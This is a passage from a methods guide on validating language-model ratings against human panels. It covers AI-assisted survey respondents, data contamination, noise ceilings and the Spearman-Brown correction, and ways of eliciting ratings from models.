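| Zhang and colleagues | Agents | Typing patterns, hidden instructions and other tests | It flags the respondent, whose ratings are then suspect |
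| Rilla and colleagues | Differences between agents and people | Text, ratings and behaviour | Yes, but ratings barely differed |

Sehgal and colleagues provide the only direct estimate of how often people get AI help with ratings. In 53 per cent of the assisted submissions, or roughly one in 200 of all submissions, ChatGPT helped with a choice, a rating or another closed-ended answer. Prolific's optional detector for AI-written answers wouldn't have caught these cases, because it screens only open-ended questions.

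The most effective test in Zhang and colleagues' study is based on how people type, so it makes sense to include one or two questions with typed answers in a rating study, even if nobody will analyse the answers. Xu and Malkin asked "What's the shape of a red ball?" Of the participants they suspected, 80 per cent called it a sphere or spherical, whereas 69 per cent of the others said "round" or "circle". Some people say "sphere" anyway, so an answer like this can only add to other evidence.

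### How AI-written ratings change the result

Suppose that a share $p$ of every item's ratings comes from the same model that the researcher is testing. The mean that the researcher sees is then

$$\text{observed mean} = (1-p) \times \text{human mean} + p \times \text{model's rating}$$

The invented panel that differs from the original one on clips A and E has means of 4, 4, 6, 6 and 5 for the five clips. The model's ratings are 1, 3, 4, 5 and 7, so the correlation is 0.56. If AI supplies a fifth of the panel's ratings, every mean moves a fifth of the way towards the model's rating. The mean for clip A falls to 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 1, or 3.4, the mean for clip E rises to 5.4, and the correlation rises to 0.80.

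| Share of ratings from AI | Observed means, clips A to E | Correlation with the model | Signed bias of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4, 4, 6, 6, 5 | 0.56 | −1.00 |
| 1 per cent | 3.97, 3.99, 5.98, 5.99, 5.02 | 0.57 | −0.99 |
| 10 per cent | 3.7, 3.9, 5.8, 5.9, 5.2 | 0.70 | −0.90 |
| 20 per cent | 3.4, 3.8, 5.6, 5.8, 5.4 | 0.80 | −0.80 |
| 40 per cent | 2.8, 3.6, 5.2, 5.6, 5.8 | 0.93 | −0.60 |

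At 1 per cent the effect is negligible, but at 40 per cent it makes mediocre agreement look excellent. The rise would probably be smaller in a real study, because participants use various chatbots, which won't all give the same ratings as the model under test. This model's ratings also vary more than the panel's, so they affect the means more.

Careless clicking usually lowers the correlation instead, because it adds noise. Gordon told Retraction Watch that the responses his team flagged were inconsistent and showed little comprehension, unlike those of real chatbots, which did better than people on nearly all measures. He suspects they came from old-fashioned survey bots. A correlation based on MTurk ratings could be too high or too low, depending on who or what supplied the bad answers.

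Even if few participants rely on AI, they can distort the ratings of individual items. Suominen's study had ten ratings per clip, so one participant who relied on AI would supply a tenth of the ratings for every clip they saw. A reliability check may not reveal the problem, because participants who use the same chatbot will tend to agree with one another.

Zhang and colleagues found a shift of this kind in real ratings. They asked respondents how ethical it is to use AI to complete online surveys. The average rating was 2.33 in the MTurk sample and 0.86 among the people tested in person. Excluding the flagged responses lowered the MTurk average to 1.22, which no longer differed significantly from the in-person average. However, the question is unusually sensitive because people who use AI for surveys may sincerely think it acceptable.

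### Models that may have seen the ratings

Psychologists have published word norms, which are average ratings of how pleasant, concrete or familiar people find thousands of words. The Glasgow norms, for example, cover 4,668 words with about 33 ratings each, according to *Machine individuality* (2026). Lists like this have been online for years, so they could easily be in models' training data. Researchers still test models against them. *Psycholinguistic Word Features* (2025) compared language models by how closely their ratings matched the Glasgow norms.

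*Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (Conde, Grandury and colleagues, 2025), a guide to producing word ratings with language models, warns that training a model on the test data makes its abilities extremely hard to evaluate. Outsiders usually can't check whether this has happened, because most developers keep their training data secret. Fully open models such as OLMo 2 and Apertus are exceptions, but they performed worse than commercial models when the guide appeared.

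The test is meant to predict how well a model will rate words that people haven't rated. A model that has memorized the published ratings may do much worse on those words than on the test. But a model that rates "funeral" as unpleasant because it was trained on thousands of ordinary stories about funerals should also be able to rate words that aren't on any list.

Models have memorized some psychological material. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) tested 21 models on four widely used questionnaires. The models could recall the questions, apply the scoring rules and choose answers that produced a given score. But a short questionnaire is easier to memorize than average ratings for thousands of words, so this result makes it reasonable to suspect that models have memorized such ratings but doesn't show that they have.

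Results on less familiar measures fit the suspicion that models have seen the standard word norms, but don't prove it. In *To Words and Beyond*, Clark, Arriaga and colleagues (2026) asked models how memorable sentences are and how long people take to read them. Without extra training, the models gave very mixed results, although models often do well on standard word norms. This difference may arise because models have seen the norms, or because people often write about what is pleasant but seldom about how long a sentence took them to read.

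Opinion polls show a similar pattern. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns found that simulated respondents came within 2.1 percentage points of a real poll on approval of President Trump, but missed by up to 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. Their report comes from Verasight, which has a commercial interest in this result.

### Moral scenarios with a few words changed

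Well-known moral scenarios have the same weakness as word norms. In 2023, researchers reported a correlation of 0.95 between people's ratings and GPT-3.5's on 464 scenarios, all from earlier psychological studies. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) pairs 30 of these scenarios with versions that use nearly the same words but mean something different. One new version changes a person's reason for cutting off a local elder's beard from "to shame him" to "to shave him".

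They recruited 400 Americans from Prolific, of whom 374 passed an attention check. Each participant rated either the original or the reworded scenarios from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). Four models got the same instructions, plus some examples with ratings, and each answered ten times. The models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 70B and Centaur, a version of Llama further trained on about 10 million human responses from psychological experiments.

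| Rater | Correlation with people, original scenarios | Correlation with people, reworded scenarios | Average change between versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | – | 2.20 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.99 | 0.64 | 1.18 |
| Centaur | 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.25 |

The last column ignores the direction of each change, so rises and falls don't cancel out. People's ratings moved by 2.20 points on average, while GPT-4o mini's moved by 0.42. When "shame" became "shave", the human mean rose from −2.94 to 0.48, but GPT-4o mini's rating rose only from −3.90 to −3.82. People approved of campaigning to release wrongfully convicted prisoners (2.60) and disapproved when the prisoners were rightfully convicted (−1.35), while GPT-4o mini approved of both (3.86 and 3.81).

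Schröder and colleagues conclude that the models respond more to a scenario's wording than to its meaning, and that they can't replace human participants. The drop in correlation alone is weaker evidence for this than it appears. Most of the original scenarios are plainly good or bad, which makes a high correlation easy to reach, whereas many of the reworded ones are closer to neutral. Some are also bizarre, such as the one about a man who stops his wife from leaving Earth or meeting aliens. Still, chance can't explain the drop, because nearly 190 people rated each version. The unchanged verdict on shaving an elder is also a mistake, whatever the correlation.

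The experiment doesn't show that the models had memorised the published ratings. They may have responded to the familiar scenario and missed the change, or treated "shave" as a typing error. In either case, a correlation of 0.99 on the old scenarios was a poor guide to the new ones. All four models are now obsolete, and current ones may well respond to the changed words. The test needs only 30 pairs of sentences, so it is easy to repeat with a current model.

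### Checks to build into a study

The safest test uses new items, which the researcher writes or photographs and keeps off the web until both the panel and the model have rated them. Including some published items of the same kind, with a similar mix of easy and difficult cases, provides a useful comparison. If the model's ratings correlate with the panel's at 0.95 on the published items but at 0.70 on the new ones, 0.70 is the better estimate of how closely the model will match people on future items.

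Where new items are hard to produce, rewording old ones is a good alternative. Different people should rate the original and the reworded version, as in Schröder and colleagues' study, so that nobody tries to be consistent with an earlier answer. For each pair, the researcher then compares the change in the human mean with the change in the model's rating. Some rewordings should keep the original meaning, to test whether the model changes its rating whenever the wording changes, which is no better than never changing it.

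A model can't have learned ratings that people gave after its training cutoff, the date at which its training text ends. But a recent panel doesn't ensure independence if earlier panels rated the same items, because the model may have learned the earlier ratings, and the old and new averages will probably be close. The cutoff applies to one version of a model, so the researcher should record which version gave the ratings. The researcher should also switch off web search, which could let the model find ratings published after the cutoff.

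For the human panel, the choice of recruitment site probably matters most. Asking participants not to use AI is easy, but the evidence that it works is weak. In Xu and Malkin's study, the flagged share on Prolific fell from 8 per cent to zero after such a request, but with 50 people in each group, the drop could be due to chance. Blocking copy and paste on MTurk produced many useless answers, so Xu and Malkin recommend recording paste events instead.

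Researchers should write down their rules for excluding participants before they see any ratings. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers, of whom 44 had noticed AI-written text in their own data. Among these 44, 57 per cent had excluded such answers and 14 per cent had kept them without any special treatment. Many treated unusually fast completion as a sign of AI use, yet Xu and Malkin's suspected AI users took longer than other participants. With this much room for judgement, a researcher could easily choose whichever rule gave the correlation they preferred.

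The rules for excluding participants should specify which tests count, how many failures lead to exclusion and how to handle borderline cases. They should never depend on how closely a participant's ratings match the model's. Removing participants whose ratings are close to the model's would lower the correlation, and removing those whose ratings differ from it would raise it.

Any rule will also exclude some genuine participants. By Zhang and colleagues' figures, a panel of 300 from Prolific would lose about 18 people, perhaps seven of them real people who had followed the instructions. Reporting the correlation with and without the excluded participants lets readers see whether excluding them changed the result.

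## How noise in the human ratings limits a correlation

Even when every panel member is a real person who pays attention, a few ratings are only a sample of what people would say about an item. If three people rate a film clip, three others would probably give it a different mean. No model can predict this sampling error, so even a perfect model would correlate below 1 with the panel's item means. Researchers can estimate this limit from the human ratings alone.

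### Why a perfect model falls short

Suppose a whole population had rated the five clips from the earlier example. A perfect model would give exactly the population's average for each clip. The original panel had only three ratings per clip, and its averages differed from the population's by a point on most clips.

| Clip | Whole population | Original panel | Difference due to chance |
|---|---|---|---|
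| A | 3 | 2 | −1 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| C | 5 | 6 | +1 |
| D | 7 | 6 | −1 |
| E | 6 | 7 | +1 |

The perfect model is right about every clip, but its correlation with this panel is 0.87 rather than 1, entirely because of who happened to be in the panel.

More ratings make these chance differences smaller. The reduction can be calculated using variance, the average squared distance of a set of numbers from their average. In a larger invented study, the population's averages for the items have a variance of 1, while different people's ratings of the same item have a variance of 4. If people rate independently, their deviations partly cancel out, and the chance variance of a mean of five ratings is 4 / 5, or 0.8. The item means then have a total variance of 1.8. Their reliability, the share of that variance that reflects real differences between items, is 1 / 1.8, or 0.56. For single ratings,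 it is 1 / (1 + 4), or 0.20.

The correlation ceiling follows from the formula for r. Random noise in the panel's means is unrelated to the perfect model's ratings, so on average it adds nothing to the numerator. But it increases the variance of those means, which makes the denominator larger. With a variance of 1 for the perfect model's ratings and 1.8 for the panel's means, the correlation is 1 / (√1 × √1.8), or about 0.75, which is the square root of the reliability.

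The Spearman-Brown formula gives the same results without the variances. If $R_1$ is the reliability of a single rating, the reliability of a mean of $k$ ratings is

$$R_k = \frac{k R_1}{1 + (k-1) R_1}$$

The last column of the next table shows one model's correlation with panels of different sizes. With a panel of five raters, the correlation is 0.70, which is 94 per cent of the ceiling. It should be the same percentage of the ceiling for the other panel sizes.

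| Ratings per item | Reliability | Ceiling | Expected correlation of the same model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| 20 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.92 |

Someone who compared a published 0.70 with a published 0.92 could easily mistake a bigger panel for a better model.

### Estimating the ceiling from one panel

In a real study, the population averages are unknown, so researchers compare one half of the panel with the other. The psychologists Charles Spearman and William Brown developed this method for mental tests in 1910, and *Estimating noise ceilings for the Pearson correlation coefficient* (2026) gives a full derivation. Researchers randomly split each item's ratings in half, average each half, and correlate the two sets of averages. This split-half correlation is the reliability of a panel half the size. The Spearman-Brown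 formula with $k = 2$ converts it to the reliability of the full panel, and the square root of that reliability is the ceiling. Because the result depends on the split, researchers repeat the procedure many times and average the results.

Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026), in *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, estimated this ceiling for ratings of how authentic AI-generated images look. Each image had ratings from 25 people, whom they split into groups of 12 and 13. The two groups' ratings correlated at 0.50, so the reliability of the full panel was 2 × 0.50 / 1.50, or 0.67, and the ceiling was the square root of that, 0.82. They had to ask the dataset's creators for the individual ratings, because published averages aren't enough for this calculation.

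Dividing an observed correlation by the ceiling gives an estimate of what it would be without noise in the human ratings. Statisticians call this the correction for attenuation, meaning weakening:

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{\text{observed}}}{\sqrt{R_k}}$$

For the model whose correlation with five raters was 0.70, the corrected value is 0.94. This is an estimate, so a study should report it alongside the observed 0.70.

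A model's ratings are noisy too if its answers to the same question vary. The observed correlation is then the noise-free correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the panel's and the model's reliabilities. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) uses this formula to rule out noise as the reason different models went wrong on almost unrelated sets of test questions when irrelevant text was added. On one benchmark, noise would have reduced a true correlation of 0.30 to no less than 0.22, so it couldn't explain correlations near zero.

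Whether to correct for the model's noise depends on how people will use the model. Anyone who plans to run it once per item will have that noise in their ratings, so they should correct only for the panel's noise. Re Depaolini and Hasson instead accounted for both. Their image-rating networks gave slightly different predictions each time they were trained, which lowered the ceiling for a single trained network from 0.82 to between 0.74 and 0.78.

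### Unequal panels and unequal disagreement

The Spearman-Brown formula assumes that every item has the same number of ratings and that people disagree about every item to the same extent. Real data often break both assumptions. Cumlin (2026), in *Rho-Perfect*, proposes an estimate of the ceiling that needs neither:

$$\rho\text{-Perfect} = \sqrt{\frac{V - N}{V}}, \qquad N = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{s_i^2}{m_i}$$

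Here $V$ is the variance of the item means, $n$ is the number of items, $m_i$ is the number of ratings of item $i$, and $s_i^2$ is the variance of those ratings. Both are sample variances, so they divide by one less than the number of values. $N$ is the average noise variance in an item mean, so $V - N$ is the variance left for real differences between items.

In the five-clip example, the squared distances of the panel's means from their average add up to 16, so $V$ is 16 / 4, or 4. The ratings have a variance of 1 for clips A, B, C and E, but 13 for clip D, which viewers rated 2, 7 and 9. Dividing each variance by three, the number of ratings per clip, and averaging the results gives an $N$ of 1.13, and clip D accounts for more than three quarters of it. The estimated ceiling is √(2.87 / 4), or 0.85, close to the 0.87 that the perfect model reached.

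The model in that example correlated with the panel at 0.95, which is above the ceiling. With five clips, this can easily happen by chance. The model's errors happened to resemble the panel's, and its correlation with the whole population is 0.85. Cumlin suggests using the formula only with at least 50 items and at least three ratings of each.

Cumlin tested the formula by using the fact that the square of its result should equal the correlation between two similar panels. No public dataset with two separate panels was available, so Cumlin split the raters in each of four existing datasets into two groups, estimated this correlation from the first group and compared the estimate with the actual correlation between the groups.

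| Dataset | Items | Ratings per item | Predicted correlation | Actual correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BVCC, speech quality | 4,974 | 8 | 0.798 | 0.801 |
| MovieLens, films | 1,349 | 5 to 583 | 0.734 | 0.728 |
| SOMOS, speech quality | 20,100 | 17 to 146 | 0.258 | 0.297 |
| MERP, emotional intensity of music | 60 | 6 to 100 | 0.499 | 0.502 |

The formula's largest error was on SOMOS, where it would put the ceiling for half the raters at 0.51 instead of 0.54. Splitting each item's ratings, so that one person could contribute to both halves, removed that error. Established methods did worse where their assumptions failed. On MovieLens, where the number of ratings varies enormously, the two groups correlated at only 0.73, but a version of the intraclass correlation (ICC), a standard family of reliability measures, gave 0.90. Both groups always came from the same study, so the test can't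 show how well the formula predicts the ratings of people recruited elsewhere or in another year.

Cumlin then applied the estimate to DNSMOS Pro, a program that predicts how good recorded speech will sound to listeners, using 2,500 clips with five ratings each.

| Clips | Program's correlation | Ceiling | Share of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.873 | 0.954 | 92% |
| Bandpass filtered (some frequencies removed) | 0.934 | 0.969 | 96% |
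| Clean | 0.621 | 0.816 | 76% |
| Bursts of distortion | 0.392 | 0.701 | 56% |

The program's correlation on clips with bursts of distortion is very low, at 0.392, partly because the ratings are noisy. But if the program had still reached 92 per cent of the ceiling, it would have scored 0.64 on these clips. Most of the fall must come from something else, such as a weakness of the program with this kind of distortion.

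### Street photographs in Huddersfield

A field study in Huddersfield, in northern England, shows how these calculations work with volunteers and uneven data. In *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing*, Parkinson, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a system that suggests walking routes that feel safer. A model describes each street photograph in words, and a second program uses the description to class the place as low, neutral or high risk. To check these classes, they collected 3,669 ratings of 494 places over 70 sessions. For each rating, a volunteer imagined standing in the place and rated how safe they would feel from 1 to 5.

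Two raters who saw the same photograph differed by 1.17 points on average. The system's classes correlated with the mean ratings at only 0.262. To find out how much of the shortfall was due to noise, Parkinson and colleagues randomly split the ratings in half 2,000 times. The halves correlated at 0.356 on average, which gives a reliability of 0.525. They report a ceiling of 0.737 on the system's correlation, but the ceiling is the square root of the reliability, which is 0.725. The error makes little difference, because the system reaches 36 per cent of the correct ceiling and they reported 35 per cent.

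Their estimate of 0.138 for the reliability of a single rating is probably too low, because it uses the mean of 7.4 ratings per photograph. Every participant saw the same 16 photographs first, and these have about 64 ratings each, which pulls the mean up. With the median of five ratings per photograph, a reliability of 0.525 implies about 0.18 for a single rating. Twenty ratings per photograph would then give a ceiling of about 0.90, compared with the 0.87 they predict.

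On either figure, noisy ratings explain only a small part of the low correlation. With unlimited ratings from the same kind of people, the system's correlation would rise from 0.26 to about 0.36. Parkinson and colleagues also tried a second version, which had scored 44 per cent higher on their benchmark, but its correlation with the ratings was 0.250. They suggest that some shared limit held both versions back. The ceiling is too far above both results to be that limit. A more likely one, which they also discuss, is that both versions learned from the same 49 photographs, taken in another country. The ceiling applies only to people like the participants, who volunteered through the project's website.

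### Misusing the ceiling

The most common mistake is to leave out the square root. Reliability is the highest share of the variance in the item means that a model could explain, which is a squared correlation. Because it looks like a correlation, researchers treat it as the highest correlation that a model could reach, which makes models look better than they are. *How Much Variance Does Your Model Explain?*, a literature review by van Bree and colleagues (2025), suggests that this misreading is the most common interpretation. The best single network in Re Depaolini and Hasson's study correlated with people at 0.63, which is 77 per cent of the true ceiling of 0.82, the square root of the reliability. Using the reliability itself, 0.67, as the ceiling would raise that figure to 94 per cent, and using the uncorrected split-half correlation of 0.50 would raise it above 100 per cent.

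Others confuse the ceiling with the performance of a typical person, which is far lower. If a single rating has a reliability of 0.20, one person's ratings would correlate at only about 0.41 with the mean ratings of 20 other people, while the ceiling is 0.91. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (Wan, Lin and Kreiss, 2026) calculates both figures for ratings of how strongly people associate phrases such as "a chiseled jawline" with women, men and non-binary people. It calls both figures ceilings, but only the higher one is a limit, and many of the 16 models tested exceeded the lower one.

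Kolling, Moussa and colleagues (2026), in *SCRIBE*, blur the same distinction when they describe a model at 100 per cent of the ceiling as having human-level agreement. They asked 921 people how strongly various properties apply to a concept, either by itself or in a sentence, and compared the answers with the averaged ratings of four language models. For concepts by themselves, the averaged model ratings correlated with the mean of eight people at 0.73, or 80 per cent of the ceiling. Based on the reported reliabilities, one more person's ratings would have correlated with that mean at only about 0.58. The models therefore agreed with the panel more closely than a typical individual would, even though they were well below what the study calls human level.

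The ceiling is also an estimate, and dividing by one that is too low can make a poor result look excellent. This risk is greatest when reliability is low. Suppose a model correlates with the panel at 0.30. If the split-half correlation is 0.15, the ceiling is 0.51 and the model reaches 59 per cent of it. If the split-half correlation is 0.05, the ceiling is 0.31 and the model reaches 97 per cent. With 50 items, chance alone can easily produce a difference of 0.10 in the split-half correlation.

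Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, studied such errors mathematically and in brain recordings. The usual estimates tended to be too high when there were few items and the true ceiling was low. Errors shared by several recordings also raise the estimate, because the formula counts them as real differences between items. Panel members who use the same chatbot would share errors in this way. When the estimate is more likely to be too low, they advise reporting a range from the uncorrected score to the corrected one, with an upper limit of 1.

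Shared errors can also push a corrected correlation above 1, the highest value a correlation can take. In Re Depaolini and Hasson's data, ratings of authenticity and image quality correlated at 0.84. Correcting for their reliabilities (0.67 and 0.76) would give about 1.18. The correction assumes that the errors in the two sets of ratings are unrelated, but the same 25 people gave both, and someone who happened to like a picture probably rated it higher on both scales.

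The ceiling on a correlation depends on how much the items differ as well as on how many people rated them, so the number of raters alone is a poor guide to it. To make the studies comparable, the second column of the next table uses the Spearman-Brown formula to adjust for their different numbers of raters.

| Study | Reliability of one rating | Ratings per item | Ceiling | Model's correlation | Share of ceiling |
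|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cumlin, all speech clips | 0.67 | 5 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 92% |
| Kolling and colleagues, concepts alone | 0.40 | 8 | 0.92 | 0.73 | 80% |
| Parkinson and colleagues, street photographs | about 0.18 | 5 (median) | 0.72 | 0.26 | 36% |
| Re Depaolini and Hasson, image authenticity | 0.07 | 25 | 0.82 | 0.63 | 77% |

Five ratings per speech clip gave a higher ceiling than 25 ratings per image, presumably because the clips ranged from clear to badly distorted speech and most people can hear the difference. It therefore makes little sense to apply a rule such as "ten raters per item" to every topic. A small pilot study can give a rough estimate of the reliability of one rating, which the Spearman-Brown formula then uses to calculate the number of raters needed. Kolling and colleagues set a good example in their reporting. They drew eight ratings per item at random, so that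 every item counted equally, repeated this 20 times, and gave a margin of error for each share of the ceiling. For concepts in sentences that strengthened the property, the share was 75 per cent, with a range of 67 to 82.

### Reliable ratings of the wrong thing

Correcting for noise assumes that the average rating from a large enough panel would be the right target. *Reliability*, a chapter of an online textbook on psychological measurement, points out that "true score", the usual name for this long-run average, is something of a misnomer. Averaging removes random errors, but if a question misleads everyone in the same direction, adding more people doesn't correct the error. A high ceiling also doesn't show what people were responding to, since Narayanan's two panels were both reliable but almost unrelated.

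Re Depaolini and Hasson tested six types of network on the image ratings. The predictions of two of them, VGG16 and VGG19, correlated with the authenticity ratings at about 0.55, or two thirds of the ceiling. But people tended to rate sharp, well-made images as more authentic, so a network could do well by judging quality alone. To test this, Re Depaolini and Hasson removed the variation that image quality could explain from both the ratings and the predictions. The correlation fell to 0.03 or less for the two VGG networks and to between 0.15 and 0.24 for the other four. Detecting the effect of image quality required a second set of ratings, on quality itself, because more authenticity ratings would only have raised the ceiling.

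## Obtaining ratings from a model

A model's ratings depend on how the researcher asks for them. In *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings*, Maier, Rismal and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o how likely it was to buy various products. Its ratings averaged 2.96 when it replied with a digit from 1 to 5 and 3.77 when it replied in a sentence that software turned into a rating, compared with an average of 4.0 for people.

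### The question

The safest starting point is the wording the panel saw. For its word ratings, *Psycholinguistic Word Features* reused the instructions from the original human studies and added a request to answer only with the number. This gives the model the same definitions of terms like "arousal" that the panel had. A new prompt makes sense when the model can't follow the original, for example when the instructions include pictures and the model reads only text.

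A researcher can ask a model how wrong an act is, or what average rating a sample of Americans would give it. The second question calls for a forecast, and a model could forecast well while giving quite different ratings of its own. Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments*, used the first kind of question for moral scenarios and the second for an international survey on family life. Either is legitimate, but researchers should report which they used.

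The items also have to make sense to people. Schröder and colleagues reworded moral scenarios from a 2023 study led by Dillion. In a newer paper that is partly a defence of that study, Dillion and colleagues found that people rated these rewordings as more confusing than the originals (2.70 against 1.45) and disagreed more about them. The models' average error was 1.08 points larger on the rewordings. After adjustment for confusion and disagreement, the gap was 0.44 points and no longer statistically significant, but a test with only 30 pairs of scenarios could miss a real gap. Better evidence comes from 72 clearer rewordings that Dillion and colleagues wrote, on which four models' ratings correlated with people's at 0.89 to 0.95. GPT-5 also predicted which scenarios people would find confusing (a correlation of 0.81), so a model could help to catch unclear items before the panel sees them.

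### One item at a time or many

Suominen asked GPT-4 for all 48 emotions in one reply, while *Psycholinguistic Word Features* used a separate prompt for each word. Combined prompts are cheaper, but one answer can influence the next. Dillion and colleagues got better estimates of how much people disagree when they asked for that number alone than when it was one of eight questions. If a researcher can't afford separate prompts, shuffling the items between runs at least keeps an item from always following the same neighbour.

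Another method that can work is to show the model two items together and ask which is better. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, had GPT-4o judge pairs of chatbot answers. It picked the answer people preferred 90.5 per cent of the time when it compared the two directly, and 88.0 per cent when it scored them separately. Models tend to favour an answer because of where it appears, so the researchers asked about each pair twice, in both orders. This method only ranks the items, though, so it can't show whether the model would give them the same scores as the panel.

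### The scale

If human ratings already exist, the model should use the same scale. For a new study, *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence in favour of a 0 to 5 scale. The study used 25 items from each of six benchmarks (standard test sets), covering moral choices, toxic statements, news summaries and other material. Twelve graduate students and six models rated all 150 items on three scales, with fractions allowed. The table gives intraclass correlations, using a version that falls when ratings differ in level as well as when they differ in order.

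| Scale | Reliability of the students' average | Reliability of the models' average | Agreement between the two averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 0.957 | 0.944 | 0.853 |
| 0 to 10 | 0.941 | 0.950 | 0.805 |
| 0 to 100 | 0.953 | 0.947 | 0.840 |

The advantage of 0 to 5 over 0 to 100 is tiny, and it doesn't hold for every task. Agreement on sentence similarity was highest on the 0 to 100 scale, and agreement on chatbot answers was highest on 0 to 10. Li and colleagues repeated the test for two models at four randomness settings and describe the order of the scales as stable, but 0 to 5 was clearly best in only five of the eight cases. The choice of model mattered far more than the choice of scale. On the 0 to 5 scale, agreement with the students ranged from 0.60 for a small Mistral model to 0.82 for GPT-4o.

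### The written digit and the average behind it

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before each one it gives every possible token a probability. Suppose that, when asked to rate a clip, a model puts a probability of 0.6 on "4" and 0.4 on "5". If the temperature, the setting that controls randomness, is 0, the model always writes the likeliest token, so the written digit is 4. The probability-weighted average uses both numbers:

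$$0.6 \times 4 + 0.4 \times 5 = 4.4$$

Three invented clips show what the written digit loses.

| Clip | Probability of 4 | Probability of 5 | Written digit | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 0.9 | 0.1 | 4 | 4.1 |
| G | 0.6 | 0.4 | 4 | 4.4 |
| H | 0.4 | 0.6 | 5 | 4.6 |

The written digits tie F with G and put H a whole point above G, although the model hardly distinguishes G from H. Wang and colleagues found that, on a nine-point scale, GPT-4o gave both answers the same digit in 17 per cent of pairs, and a small Llama model did so in 35 per cent. In these ties, the weighted average was higher for the better answer about 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. GPT-4o tied slightly more often on a 99-point scale (20 per cent). Across all their tests, the weighted average did better than the written rating in 92 of 120 comparisons. *Psycholinguistic Word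 Features* also found that the weighted average generally matched human word ratings better.

Researchers who can't see the probabilities can approximate the weighted average by asking the model the same question repeatedly at a temperature of 1 and averaging the answers. For clip G, the mean of ten answers would typically be off by about 0.15, and the mean of a hundred by about 0.05. Lower temperatures give too much weight to the most likely answer. At 0.5, the probabilities for clip G become 0.69 and 0.31, and the average moves to about 4.3. At 0, repeating the question adds almost no information.

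Asking the model for an explanation before it gives a number tends to concentrate its probabilities on fewer numbers. In Wang and colleagues' tests, asking for the explanation first cut the spread of GPT-4o's probabilities by more than half, which removes much of the information that the weighted average uses. For scoring tasks, the weighted average was more accurate without the explanation in 30 of 40 comparisons.

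The method can also fail in ways that are easy to miss. A model may start its reply with "My answer is", so that the first token isn't a digit. Some providers reveal only the 20 most likely tokens, which can't cover a scale from 0 to 100. If the digits hold only half of the total probability, the researcher has to divide the weighted sum by 0.5, or a rating of 4.4 will come out as 2.2. Any strange rating is worth checking against the raw output. In *Psycholinguistic Word Features*, for example, a Gemma model rated "lemon" 0.01 out of 5 for taste, while people rated it 4.45.

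Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (*Survey Response Generation*, 2025) advise against using token probabilities at all. They compared eight ways of getting answers to political surveys from ten open models, using 32 million simulated responses. Methods based on token probabilities did worst, partly because they produced more invalid answers. Methods that allowed the model to write only a valid option did best. But three of the four surveys asked which party or candidate a person had voted for, and such answers have no meaningful average. On the fourth, which used a five-point scale, the differences were small. The results are a good reason to restrict a model to valid answers, but they provide little evidence about averaging the digits of a rating scale.

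### Free text matched to anchor statements

Maier and colleagues argue that models give unrealistic ratings because researchers ask them for digits. In their alternative, semantic similarity rating, the model answers in free text. A separate embedding model turns the answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and does the same for five anchor statements, one for each point on the scale. The anchor for 1 might be "It's very unlikely that I'd buy it." The closer the answer is to an anchor, the more probability the method assigns to that anchor's rating.

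Suppose the similarities to the five anchors are 0.50, 0.52, 0.55, 0.60 and 0.58. Subtracting the lowest leaves 0, 0.02, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.08, and dividing by their total of 0.25 gives probabilities of 0, 0.08, 0.20, 0.40 and 0.32. The average rating is 3.96. Maier and colleagues repeated this with six sets of anchors and averaged the results.

They tested the method on 57 surveys in which 9,300 Americans had rated ideas for personal care products. For each participant, they gave GPT-4o or Gemini 2.0 Flash a demographic profile and the same product description. The table shows the results for GPT-4o. All the authors work for Colgate-Palmolive, which sells such products, or for PyMC Labs, which publishes software for the method, so both employers stand to gain if the method succeeds.

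| How GPT-4o answered | Correlation with people, product shown as an image | Correlation with people, text only | Similarity of the distributions, image (1 = identical) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.26 |
| Free text, then scored by GPT-4o | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| Free text matched to anchors | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.88 |

Free text greatly improved the distribution of ratings, because GPT-4o's digits were mostly 3s while people mostly chose 4 or 5. Its effect on the order of the products is much less clear. When GPT-4o saw only text, plain digits had the higher correlation.

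Maier and colleagues report that their method reached 90 per cent of the maximum attainable correlation. They use the uncorrected correlation between two halves of the human sample as the maximum, which is lower than the true maximum. Their figures imply that the halves correlated at about 0.75, which would put the method nearer to 80 per cent of the true maximum.

They also adjusted the anchors by hand on the same 57 surveys, and acknowledge that nobody knows how well these would work elsewhere. A small follow-up, Vera Pichardo's *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data* (2026), suggests that the wording of the anchors matters a great deal. Pichardo checked how often the method recovered the known intended ratings of written answers. Anchors in everyday language did so 29 percentage points more often than anchors in formal survey language. Asking Claude Haiku 4.5 directly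 to rate the same kind of text was 87 per cent accurate, better than either version of the embedding method.

### Refusals and unusable answers

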